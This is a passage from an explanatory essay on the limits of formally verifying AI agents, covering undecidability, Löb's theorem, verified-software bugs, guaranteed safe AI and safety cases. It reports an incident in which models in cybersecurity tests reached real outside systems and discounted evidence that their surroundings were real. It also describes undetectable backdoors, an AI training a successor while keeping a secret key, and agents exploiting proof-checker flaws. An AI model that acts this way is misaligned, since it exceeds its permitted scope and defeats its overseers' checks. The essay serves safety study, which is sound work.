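The argument also assumes that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. These abilities make its safety undecidable only if harm depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. Suppose the delivery robot runs any program its operator submits, but only displays the result on a screen and never sends it to the motors. The robot can simulate every program, yet it is easy to prove that no submitted program will move it.

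Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution would have to simulate R. Their proof does not need this claim, and verifiers that use invariants do not have to simulate R.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) uses a more general model. An agent's policy assigns an action to every history of earlier actions and observations, and a set G contains the acceptable histories. An agent passes if its history always stays in G. Jilk assumes that some histories are unacceptable, and that after any acceptable history and any next observation, at least one action keeps the history acceptable. He infers from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it passes.

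The proof also needs at least one programmable agent that passes, and Jilk's assumptions do not guarantee this. Suppose the rule is that every action must match the observation that follows it. Each possible observation has a matching action, so the rule meets the assumptions. But the agent has to act before it sees the observation, so no agent can follow the rule reliably, and the correct verdict is always "fails". The theorem holds for ordinary rules that some program can follow.

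Jilk notes that the result does not rule out a proof about a particular agent, and an agent that never acts is easy to verify. He objects to the amount of work involved, since developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and a proof about a learning agent would have to cover every history it might learn from. AI provers have since made such proofs take much less work for ordinary software, but not for large learned policies.

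The possibility of an attack is a better reason to consider arbitrary programs, because someone who breaks into an agent could replace its code with anything. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating his corrigibility conditions. His proof again uses an agent that idles during a computation and misbehaves if the computation halts. He extends the result to overseers with more than ordinary computing power, but he gives the agents the same extra power.

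A defender can avoid judging arbitrary code by having a computer compare the agent's code with the copy that the designers verified and refuse to run it if the two differ. This check is decidable because it compares the code itself, not its behaviour. The defender still has to protect the checker and the reference copy from the attacker.

Nayebi avoids this limit by checking only what the agent does within a fixed number of steps, H. He states that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. But the test in his proof runs the agent repeatedly and classifies it as safe whenever the estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent with a 10 per cent risk, such as the delivery robot in the short corridor, would almost always pass. An exact answer may require the verifier to follow every possible sequence of random events, and 100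 coin tosses have about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Even an exact answer would not rule out violations after step H.

### Programs designed for proof

The main reply to these results is that designers can choose which programs to run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise predict some consequences of particular programs every day, and could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

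Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected this reply. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs. A superintelligence, in their view, would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. But some programs written in a Turing-complete language can still be verified. The 123 libraries that Claude verified came from ordinary software projects, whose programmers had not restricted themselves to a special language for the sake of proof.

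One of the paper's own examples now supports the reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, that halts after writing the most symbols possible for a machine of its size. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that researchers had been unable to determine whether about 40 five-state machines halt. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state machines halt, and a computer checked the proof. People can therefore solve every case of a given size even when the problem is undecidable in general.

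Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe how designers could limit themselves to systems proven to have a desired property. Designers would start with a finite set of components proven to have the property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems, all of which have the property. The method excludes some systems that would also be safe.

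Melo and colleagues also recommend systems that always halt. A feedforward neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might not, so they propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The final states should be few enough, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is too strong, because halting alone does not make safety decidable. Suppose the robot runs n steps of the computation C at the start of trip n, and breaks the vase only if C has halted by then. Every trip ends, but the robot eventually breaks a vase if and only if C halts. The proposal works when the input size is also fixed, because a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ possible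 inputs to a network that takes L bits.

The restriction forces designers to reject any component without a proof, even a harmless one, which excludes most large trained networks. Melo and colleagues suggest wrapping such a network in a filter that replaces unacceptable outputs with an acceptable default. Any such filter prevents some useful work and needs an exact rule for judging each output.

A step limit prevents the agent from finishing tasks that need more steps. Designers could restart the agent, but if it keeps its memory between runs, the runs together form one long computation, and the limit on each run does not bound its total length.

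Gumbau Mezquita argues that a generally intelligent system must be capable of unrestricted computation, so no one can certify such a system. But a step limit doesn't have to remove any practical ability. A program that finishes a task in fewer than 10³⁰ steps will still finish it with a counter that stops it at 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take over 30,000 years to reach that limit. If the inputs are also bounded, the limit makes safety decidable, but it doesn't make the answer easier to find.

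### Finite systems

Every real computer has finite memory, so undecidability in the strict sense does not apply to it. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs deterministically on a fixed input and has not halted after 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A verifier can therefore determine whether it halts by running it for 2ᴹ steps.

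Checking every state may take far too long. Melo and colleagues consider a system with 2⁸⁰ states tractable, and contrast it with one that has a megabit of memory. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ states per second would get through 2⁸⁰ states in about two weeks. A megabit of memory has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ states, too many for any physical machine to enumerate.

Good verifiers use arguments that cover many inputs at once instead of checking each input separately, as in Claude's proofs about the libraries. This works only if the system has regularities to exploit, and a trained network is not guaranteed to have them.

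Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking even one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt. Like the NP-completeness of neural network verification, this result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that a system built for verification will be hard to check.

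Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also uses this theorem against Melo and colleagues, concluding that no general procedure can certify safety across every possible finite hardware configuration. This result, too, is about all cases at once, but designers need proofs for the hardware they use, and they can sometimes prove a particular statement for every size by induction.

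### Agents that change themselves

An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds a successor, may produce a program its designers never examined. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function that takes a program and returns the modified program. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification changes its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

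The inference does not hold for every kind of change, because the theorem applies only when the modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Designers can try to rule out such modifications. For example, if the delivery robot learns new routes every night but cannot alter its shield, the proof about the shield still covers every version of the robot.

Jilk considers a similar arrangement for successors that an agent builds. A monitor cannot perfectly enforce the rule "build only successors that follow the rules", because it would have to determine whether an arbitrary program follows the rules. It could instead require every successor to contain the same monitor. Jilk notes that successors would then need the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings. A delivery robot could build a faster delivery robot under this requirement, but probably not a drone.

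### Löb's theorem

A different problem arises when the agent itself relies on proofs to decide whether a successor is safe. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then φ." It assumes that T proves □φ → φ and has three steps:

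- If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S. By the meaning of S, T then proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □φ.
- Together with □φ → φ, this gives □S → φ, which is the sentence S.
- T has now proved S, so it also proves □S. From □S and □S → φ it proves φ.

A consistent system T cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

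Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose the robot's planner takes an action only after proving in T that the action is harmless. Its designers offer it a faster planner that follows the same rule. The old planner cannot predict exactly what the faster one will do, so it has to reason in general terms:

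1. The new planner takes an action only if T proves that the action is harmless.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action of the new planner is harmless.

The old planner cannot prove line 2 in T, so it cannot use this argument to approve a replacement, even though the replacement follows exactly the same rule.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives a similar example with two generations of an AI system, but it goes too far in concluding that no containment mechanism can be foolproof. The old planner could check each of the new planner's proofs as it arrives, without trusting T in general, because each valid proof shows directly that a particular action is harmless. Human designers can also work in a stronger formal system that proves T reliable. The obstacle arises when an agent has to approve a successor in advance, without knowing its actions, and has no stronger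 system to use.

One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that Tₙ is reliable. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. The chain ends after 100 successors, and each can prove less than the one before it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions that avoid this decline, but they regarded the underlying problem as only partly solved. Jilk, who also cites a related proposal by the mathematician Nik Weaver, observes that these solutions limit what the agent or its successors can do.

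Too much trust causes a different failure. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent may postpone a task if it can prove that its successor will complete it. If each version of the robot trusts the next one to deliver the parcel, every version can postpone the delivery and the parcel never arrives.

Later work replaced certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It learns to trust its future judgements, which means roughly that it gives a statement a high probability on the assumption that it will later do the same. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the trust falls short of certainty. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run and set no useful limit on the error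 at a given moment. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

The obstacle also remains when proofs are limited in length. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, so agents with finite time and memory can face a similar problem.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Undecidability is not a problem for a fixed network with bounded inputs, and such a network may have no successors. It can still contain a flaw that nobody can find in practice, as Shafi Goldwasser and others showed under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

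"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes how a company that trains a classifier for a client could secretly plant a flaw in it. Anyone with a secret key can then slightly change almost any input to get the output they want. The company can do this to any classifier so that a client who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot efficiently find any input on which the flawed and honest versions differ. For certain training methods, even a client who can see all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell the two versions apart. A network can therefore look exactly like a robust one even though almost every input has a nearby input that produces the wrong output.

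A client who demands a proof of robustness is protected against this flaw, because the flawed network is not robust and no sound verifier will certify it. But running a fast verifier on the finished network does not solve the client's problem, because any fast, sound verifier must also fail to certify nearly all the honest networks of this kind. Otherwise, its results would distinguish them from the flawed ones, which the theorem rules out.

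A proof would need something more, such as a much longer computation, information that only the builder has, or a training method that produces networks that are easier to verify. Requiring a proof moves the burden from the client, who would otherwise have to find the flaw, to the builder, who has to prove that there is none. Clients must then reject even networks without a flaw if the builders cannot supply a proof.

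Clients can also limit the damage without examining the network. If a verified program blocks a command, it will block that command even when someone uses the secret key. In 2024 Goldwasser and others showed that clients can sometimes remove a planted flaw without detecting it, although the methods cover only fairly simple kinds of learning problem.

These results assume a builder who deliberately hides the flaw with cryptographic techniques, so they do not show that ordinary training produces equally well-hidden flaws. The assumption would be more realistic if an AI system with harmful goals trained its own successor, since it would control the training and could keep the key.

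## Where a proof stops: from the model to the deployed system

Designers who have proved everything they want about a program still have to run it on a physical machine, in surroundings they can describe only approximately. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this step from proof to physical system long before anyone tried to verify learning agents.

### The dispute over program verification

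De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate, generalise and use it. Even with this scrutiny, Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw. A proof about a program gets no such scrutiny. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will read.

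Two of their other objections don't depend on readers. People's requirements for a program are informal, so the step from those requirements to the formal program must be informal too. A proof about one program also may not carry over to another that differs by a single line. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its spare safeguards, so that any failure is massive. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none.

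Claude's proofs about 123 widely used libraries refute the prediction by De Millo and his co-authors that no automatic verifier would ever report success on a complex real program. A small proof checker now checks the proofs that they thought no person would read. Their point about the informal step still holds.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued more generally that deduction alone can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but only experience can show how a program in use behaves, because the program is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen. A proof about the delivery robot's planner therefore doesn't cover its circuit board, which may overheat. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

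Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that his argument would also count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that "absolute" verification is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, while "relative" verification applies to them but is not conclusive.

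The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In 1989 the logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, described program verification as applied mathematics, whose theorems are about a model and are useful to the extent that the model fits. He called treating the model as the thing itself the "Fallacy of Identification". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, likewise compares verification to physics, where Newton's laws are accurate enough to land a man on the Moon although they fail for electrons. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes proof makes testing unnecessary.

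Barwise thought that models of computers are better than most, because engineers build computers and understand them well. He worried more about models of a computer's surroundings and users. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her physical abilities. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. This is a problem for proofs about agents, because the harms that people fear from agents mostly occur in those surroundings.

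### The wet floor

The delivery robot can break its specification without any fault in its computer. Suppose it has a certificate for the policy of always taking the long corridor. The model contains nothing breakable there, so the proved risk is 0 and the limit is 0.01. Then somebody puts a glass case in the corridor, and a cleaner leaves the floor wet. The robot now skids and breaks the glass on 2 per cent of its trips, which is twice the limit. If people replace the glass each time and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one breakage in 100 trips is

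1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The proof contains no mistake, and the robot runs exactly the program that the designers verified.

Suppose the designers had used a more cautious model, which assumed only that the risk in the long corridor is between 0 and 0.03 per trip. A sound verifier must allow for the worst value, 0.03, so it would not have issued the certificate. This model is an over-approximation, so it covers the wet floor even if none of the designers thought of wet floors.

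The drawback is that the robot can do much less. The short corridor has a risk of 0.1 and the long one a possible risk of 0.03, so neither meets the limit. The robot's best option is to take the long corridor on one trip in three and otherwise stay where it is, which reduces its value from 0.656 to about 0.22. If the floor is in fact dry and the corridor empty, the robot makes fewer deliveries without being any safer.

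Designers can narrow the range with evidence. As before, 299 clean trips would support a limit of 0.01, but only for floors like those in the trials. The range is also an assumption. If a soapy floor raised the risk to 0.05, even a certificate for a limit of 0.03 would be wrong.

The modeler must also choose how to represent the weather or the cleaner. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten. If the model treats wetness as a random event, the risk per trip is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and the robot passes. If the model doesn't assign a probability to wetness, the verifier assumes the worst case, a wet floor, so the risk is 0.02 and the robot fails. The random model is more precise, but its estimate is wrong if deliveries happen mostly on cleaning days.

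### Bugs in verified software

Software with machine-checked proofs has been in use long enough to show where such gaps occur. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the verified protocols, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Comparable systems without proofs had many protocol bugs.

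Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions in a few hundred lines of code. One server could only handle client requests that arrived in one piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another needed a network that never lost or repeated messages, but used a protocol that allows both. In one of the tools, a script read the verifier's report only as far as the error count and missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, the script approved any program.

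One of the specification bugs was an omission. The specification did not require that a server avoid carrying out the same request twice. The researchers disabled the code that prevents this by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

A newer test gave a similar result for software written by AI. Ten AI agents had built a compression library and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had a Claude agent search the library for bugs using about 106 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime system of Lean, the language used for the proofs. It also found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody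 had verified.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, but at least four were in parts that were supposed to be verified. Cryspen, which makes the libraries, maintains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that in its experience bugs appear in unverified parts, while large verified parts have stayed free of them.

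| Study | Verified software | Bugs found | Inside the verified part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | Three distributed systems | 16 | 0 |
| kirancodes | A compression library | 2 | 0 |
| Kobeissi | Two cryptographic libraries | 13 | At least 4 |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as verified. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, describes a case in which the formal specification of an encryption method computed a different function from the published standard. The proof that should have compared the code with this specification was on a list of proofs that the tools accept without checking, but the project's status page marked that part as verified. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch between code and specification but could not have shown which of the two was wrong.

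AI agents now help to find such errors. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, agents could try to prove that a specification was false for the reference program, impossible for any program to meet, or in conflict with another specification. They found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of these and Codex 30, with 25 in common. This overlap would suggest that they missed only one or two if they had searched independently, but they may well overlook the same things. The method also cannot detect a specification that is consistent and true but leaves something out. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents build verified checkers, concludes that nobody can prove a specification adequate. Reviewers of that project found defects in the published standards.

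The proof checker can be at fault too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function in Lean whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. Anything follows from such a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's small proof-checking core was sound, but the false proof used an option that also trusts the compiler. Users can see this by listing the assumptions the proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days. A gatekeeper that accepts proofs from an untrusted AI system would have to forbid such options, because the system could otherwise look for flaws in the compiler instead of a safe plan.

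### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

All these bugs were in software, where engineers can write down most of what the system has to deal with. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI use world models and gatekeepers to extend formal verification to the physical world, which has revived the old dispute.

Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols and that existing proofs about physical systems cover little. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson added that self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

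Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world, and that time might be better spent asking what could go wrong. Nora Ammann, who defends the approach, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it cannot predict the temperature itself. The range of 0 to 0.03 for the wet floor relies on the same reasoning and has the same drawback.

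Their main example was a machine that makes DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested that such machines should come with a proof that they cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson argued that this would require simulating a human body, when the best simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. Ammann proposed an over-approximation that would reject any virus that might be able to enter a human cell, along with some useful therapies. Omohundro said the proposal was simpler still, with a safety board approving a list of sequences and the machine provably refusing all others.

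The objection about simulation doesn't apply to Omohundro's version, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But the proof then shows only that the machine follows the list, and the board must still judge whether the sequences on it are harmless. Ammann's version keeps some biology inside the model, so it also depends on the assumption that a sequence can do harm only by entering cells, which Dickson had already pointed out is false.

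A critic asked how anybody could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann, defending the approach, accepted that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits power grids, supply chains and other areas with good scientific models. To prevent manipulation, Ammann would keep people from interacting directly with a dangerous system and release only outputs that have passed a check. That may work for a schedule or a circuit design, but it does not help with an agent whose job is to advise people. Under this restriction, the delivery robot would also have to stop talking to the operator at its off switch.

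Dickson also asked how we would know that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Users who reach a system over the internet cannot inspect it at all. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but accepted that people would still need reasons to trust the hardware. Omohundro said that proofs about software are enough for attacks through the intended digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device and of what the attacker can do. A proof about physical attacks covers only the attackers included in its model.

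Hatfield-Dodds considered neural networks with billions of parameters hopelessly large to verify. Ammann largely agreed and replied that the guarantees are meant to be about the formal world model, not large AI models. Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that verified tools could replace agents, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers.

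Omohundro's strongest argument is that a complex system without a proof probably has flaws, and a sufficiently capable AI system will find them. This argument does not depend on proofs being easy. If it is right, the difficulty of proof is a reason to worry about deploying such systems, not to give up on verification. However, the argument does not make the missing world models any easier to write.

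### What has been tested since

Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that less than a year had passed since the main proposal. Evidence has since emerged on some of the predictions each side made.

Ammann and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs take much less work, and it has. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a researcher working with Claude verified an important component of the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. People still had to supply the new ideas for the proof. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are on a far larger scale. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but was too pessimistic about software in expecting major support for verification to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all.

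Dickson also expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacle, and the record supports him on this point. The defects in *Vero* and in the cryptographic libraries were errors about what to prove. The verified agent framework PocketFlow and the file monitor Tether are limited demonstrations, because both work inside a computer, where programmers decide which actions exist, which nobody can do for a physical space such as a corridor.

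### What is different about learning agents

A learning agent may change after engineers have checked it, whereas a bridge or a compression library stays much the same. An update to a neural network can change millions of weights at once, so the old objection about a program that differs by one line applies in full. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can change its behaviour even while its weights stay the same. A proof about a fixed shield still holds after either kind of change, but a proof about the network has to be repeated.

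An agent can also change the conditions it was tested in. Suppose the robot's wheels carry water in from the loading bay, and each trip makes the long corridor slightly more slippery. The risk of a breakage is 0.0002 on the first trip, 0.0004 on the second, and so on. A test of the first 50 trips would find no breakages about 77 per cent of the time, and each of those trips is within the limit of 0.01. Every later trip exceeds that limit, and the chance of at least one breakage in 100 trips is about 64 per cent. The designers could find no fault with the test, because the floor was in good condition when they ran it.

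Agents that search for good plans can also end up searching for errors in the model. Suppose a larger building has 20 routes, each with a true risk of 0.05. The model is right about 19 of them but gives the last one a risk of 0. A robot that picked a route at random would be misled on one trip in 20. A robot that looks for a route with a risk of at most 0.01 finds only the last one and takes it every time, without any intent to deceive. The better the robot searches, the more reliably it finds the mistake. An error rate that would be tolerable for a passive system may therefore not be tolerable for an agent.

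Some recent incidents show that a basic assumption about a test can fail. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left a connection to the internet open. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

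These incidents involved no formal proof, but the guarantee for PocketFlow rests on the same kind of assumption, that the agent can affect the world only through the verified interface. A proof that assumed the tests were isolated could have been valid and would still have prevented none of the incidents. The incidents also show why an agent's own beliefs are a poor second barrier, since the models had adopted the testers' mistaken belief.

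### Monitoring and safety cases

If a guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, designers can at least check those assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a safer policy when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds liked this idea but remarked that it would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee. The remark is fair if "guarantee" is taken literally, but when a proof depends on an assumption, such as a dry floor, designers have good reason to check it.

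What the monitor watches matters a great deal. Suppose the robot skids on one trip in five when the floor is wet, and one skid in ten breaks something, which gives the risk of 0.02. A monitor that waits for broken glass always reacts too late. If the robot stops for good at its first skid, the chance of a breakage over 100 planned trips falls from 87 to 10 per cent. The first trip still has a risk of 0.02, so only a check before the robot sets off can bring the risk back within the limit. A sensor that detects at least half of all wet floors would be enough, provided the floors it misses are no more slippery than the rest.

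Ammann describes a related design in which a complicated controller runs the system as long as a simple, trusted backup could still bring it to safety. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead, instead of proving that the complicated controller will always be safe. Designers can also approve a system for a limited period and shut it down at the end unless they verify it again. Both measures, like a gatekeeper, need a safe state to return to, but some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone.

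Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power bring these pieces together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Part of one for the robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner never chooses the short corridor | Proof about the program |
| The motors carry out the planner's commands | Tests of the machine |
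| The robot waits if the sensor reports water | Proof about the program |
| The sensor reports water when the floor is wet | Tests on wet floors |
| Nothing breakable stands in the long corridor | Daily inspection |
| The limit of 0.01 covers what people care about | Review by people who use the building |

Even the best-verified systems need the other kinds of evidence. Paulson notes that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, its use with other software, and whether its functions do what users expect. For the distributed systems, Fonseca and his co-authors built tests for only the unverified parts and their connections to the rest, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They also tested the specifications by deliberately damaging the code. If a damaged program still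 passes verification, the specification may be missing something.

For a limit as loose as 0.01, engineers could simply test the whole robot 299 times. A proof becomes valuable when the limit is much stricter. Suppose the limit is one breakage in a million trips, which would take about three million clean trials. If a proof shows that a breakage can occur only when both the floor sensor and the brakes fail, the engineers can test the two parts separately. About 3,000 clean trials each would show, with 95 per cent confidence for each part, that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the risk is then at most

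0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This saves more than 99 per cent of the trials, but much of that saving depends on assuming that the sensor and the brakes fail independently. If the thin film of water that the sensor misses also makes the brakes fail, the two fail together, and the risk could be as high as 0.001. To find out, the engineers would have to test the brakes on the floors that the sensor reports as dry.
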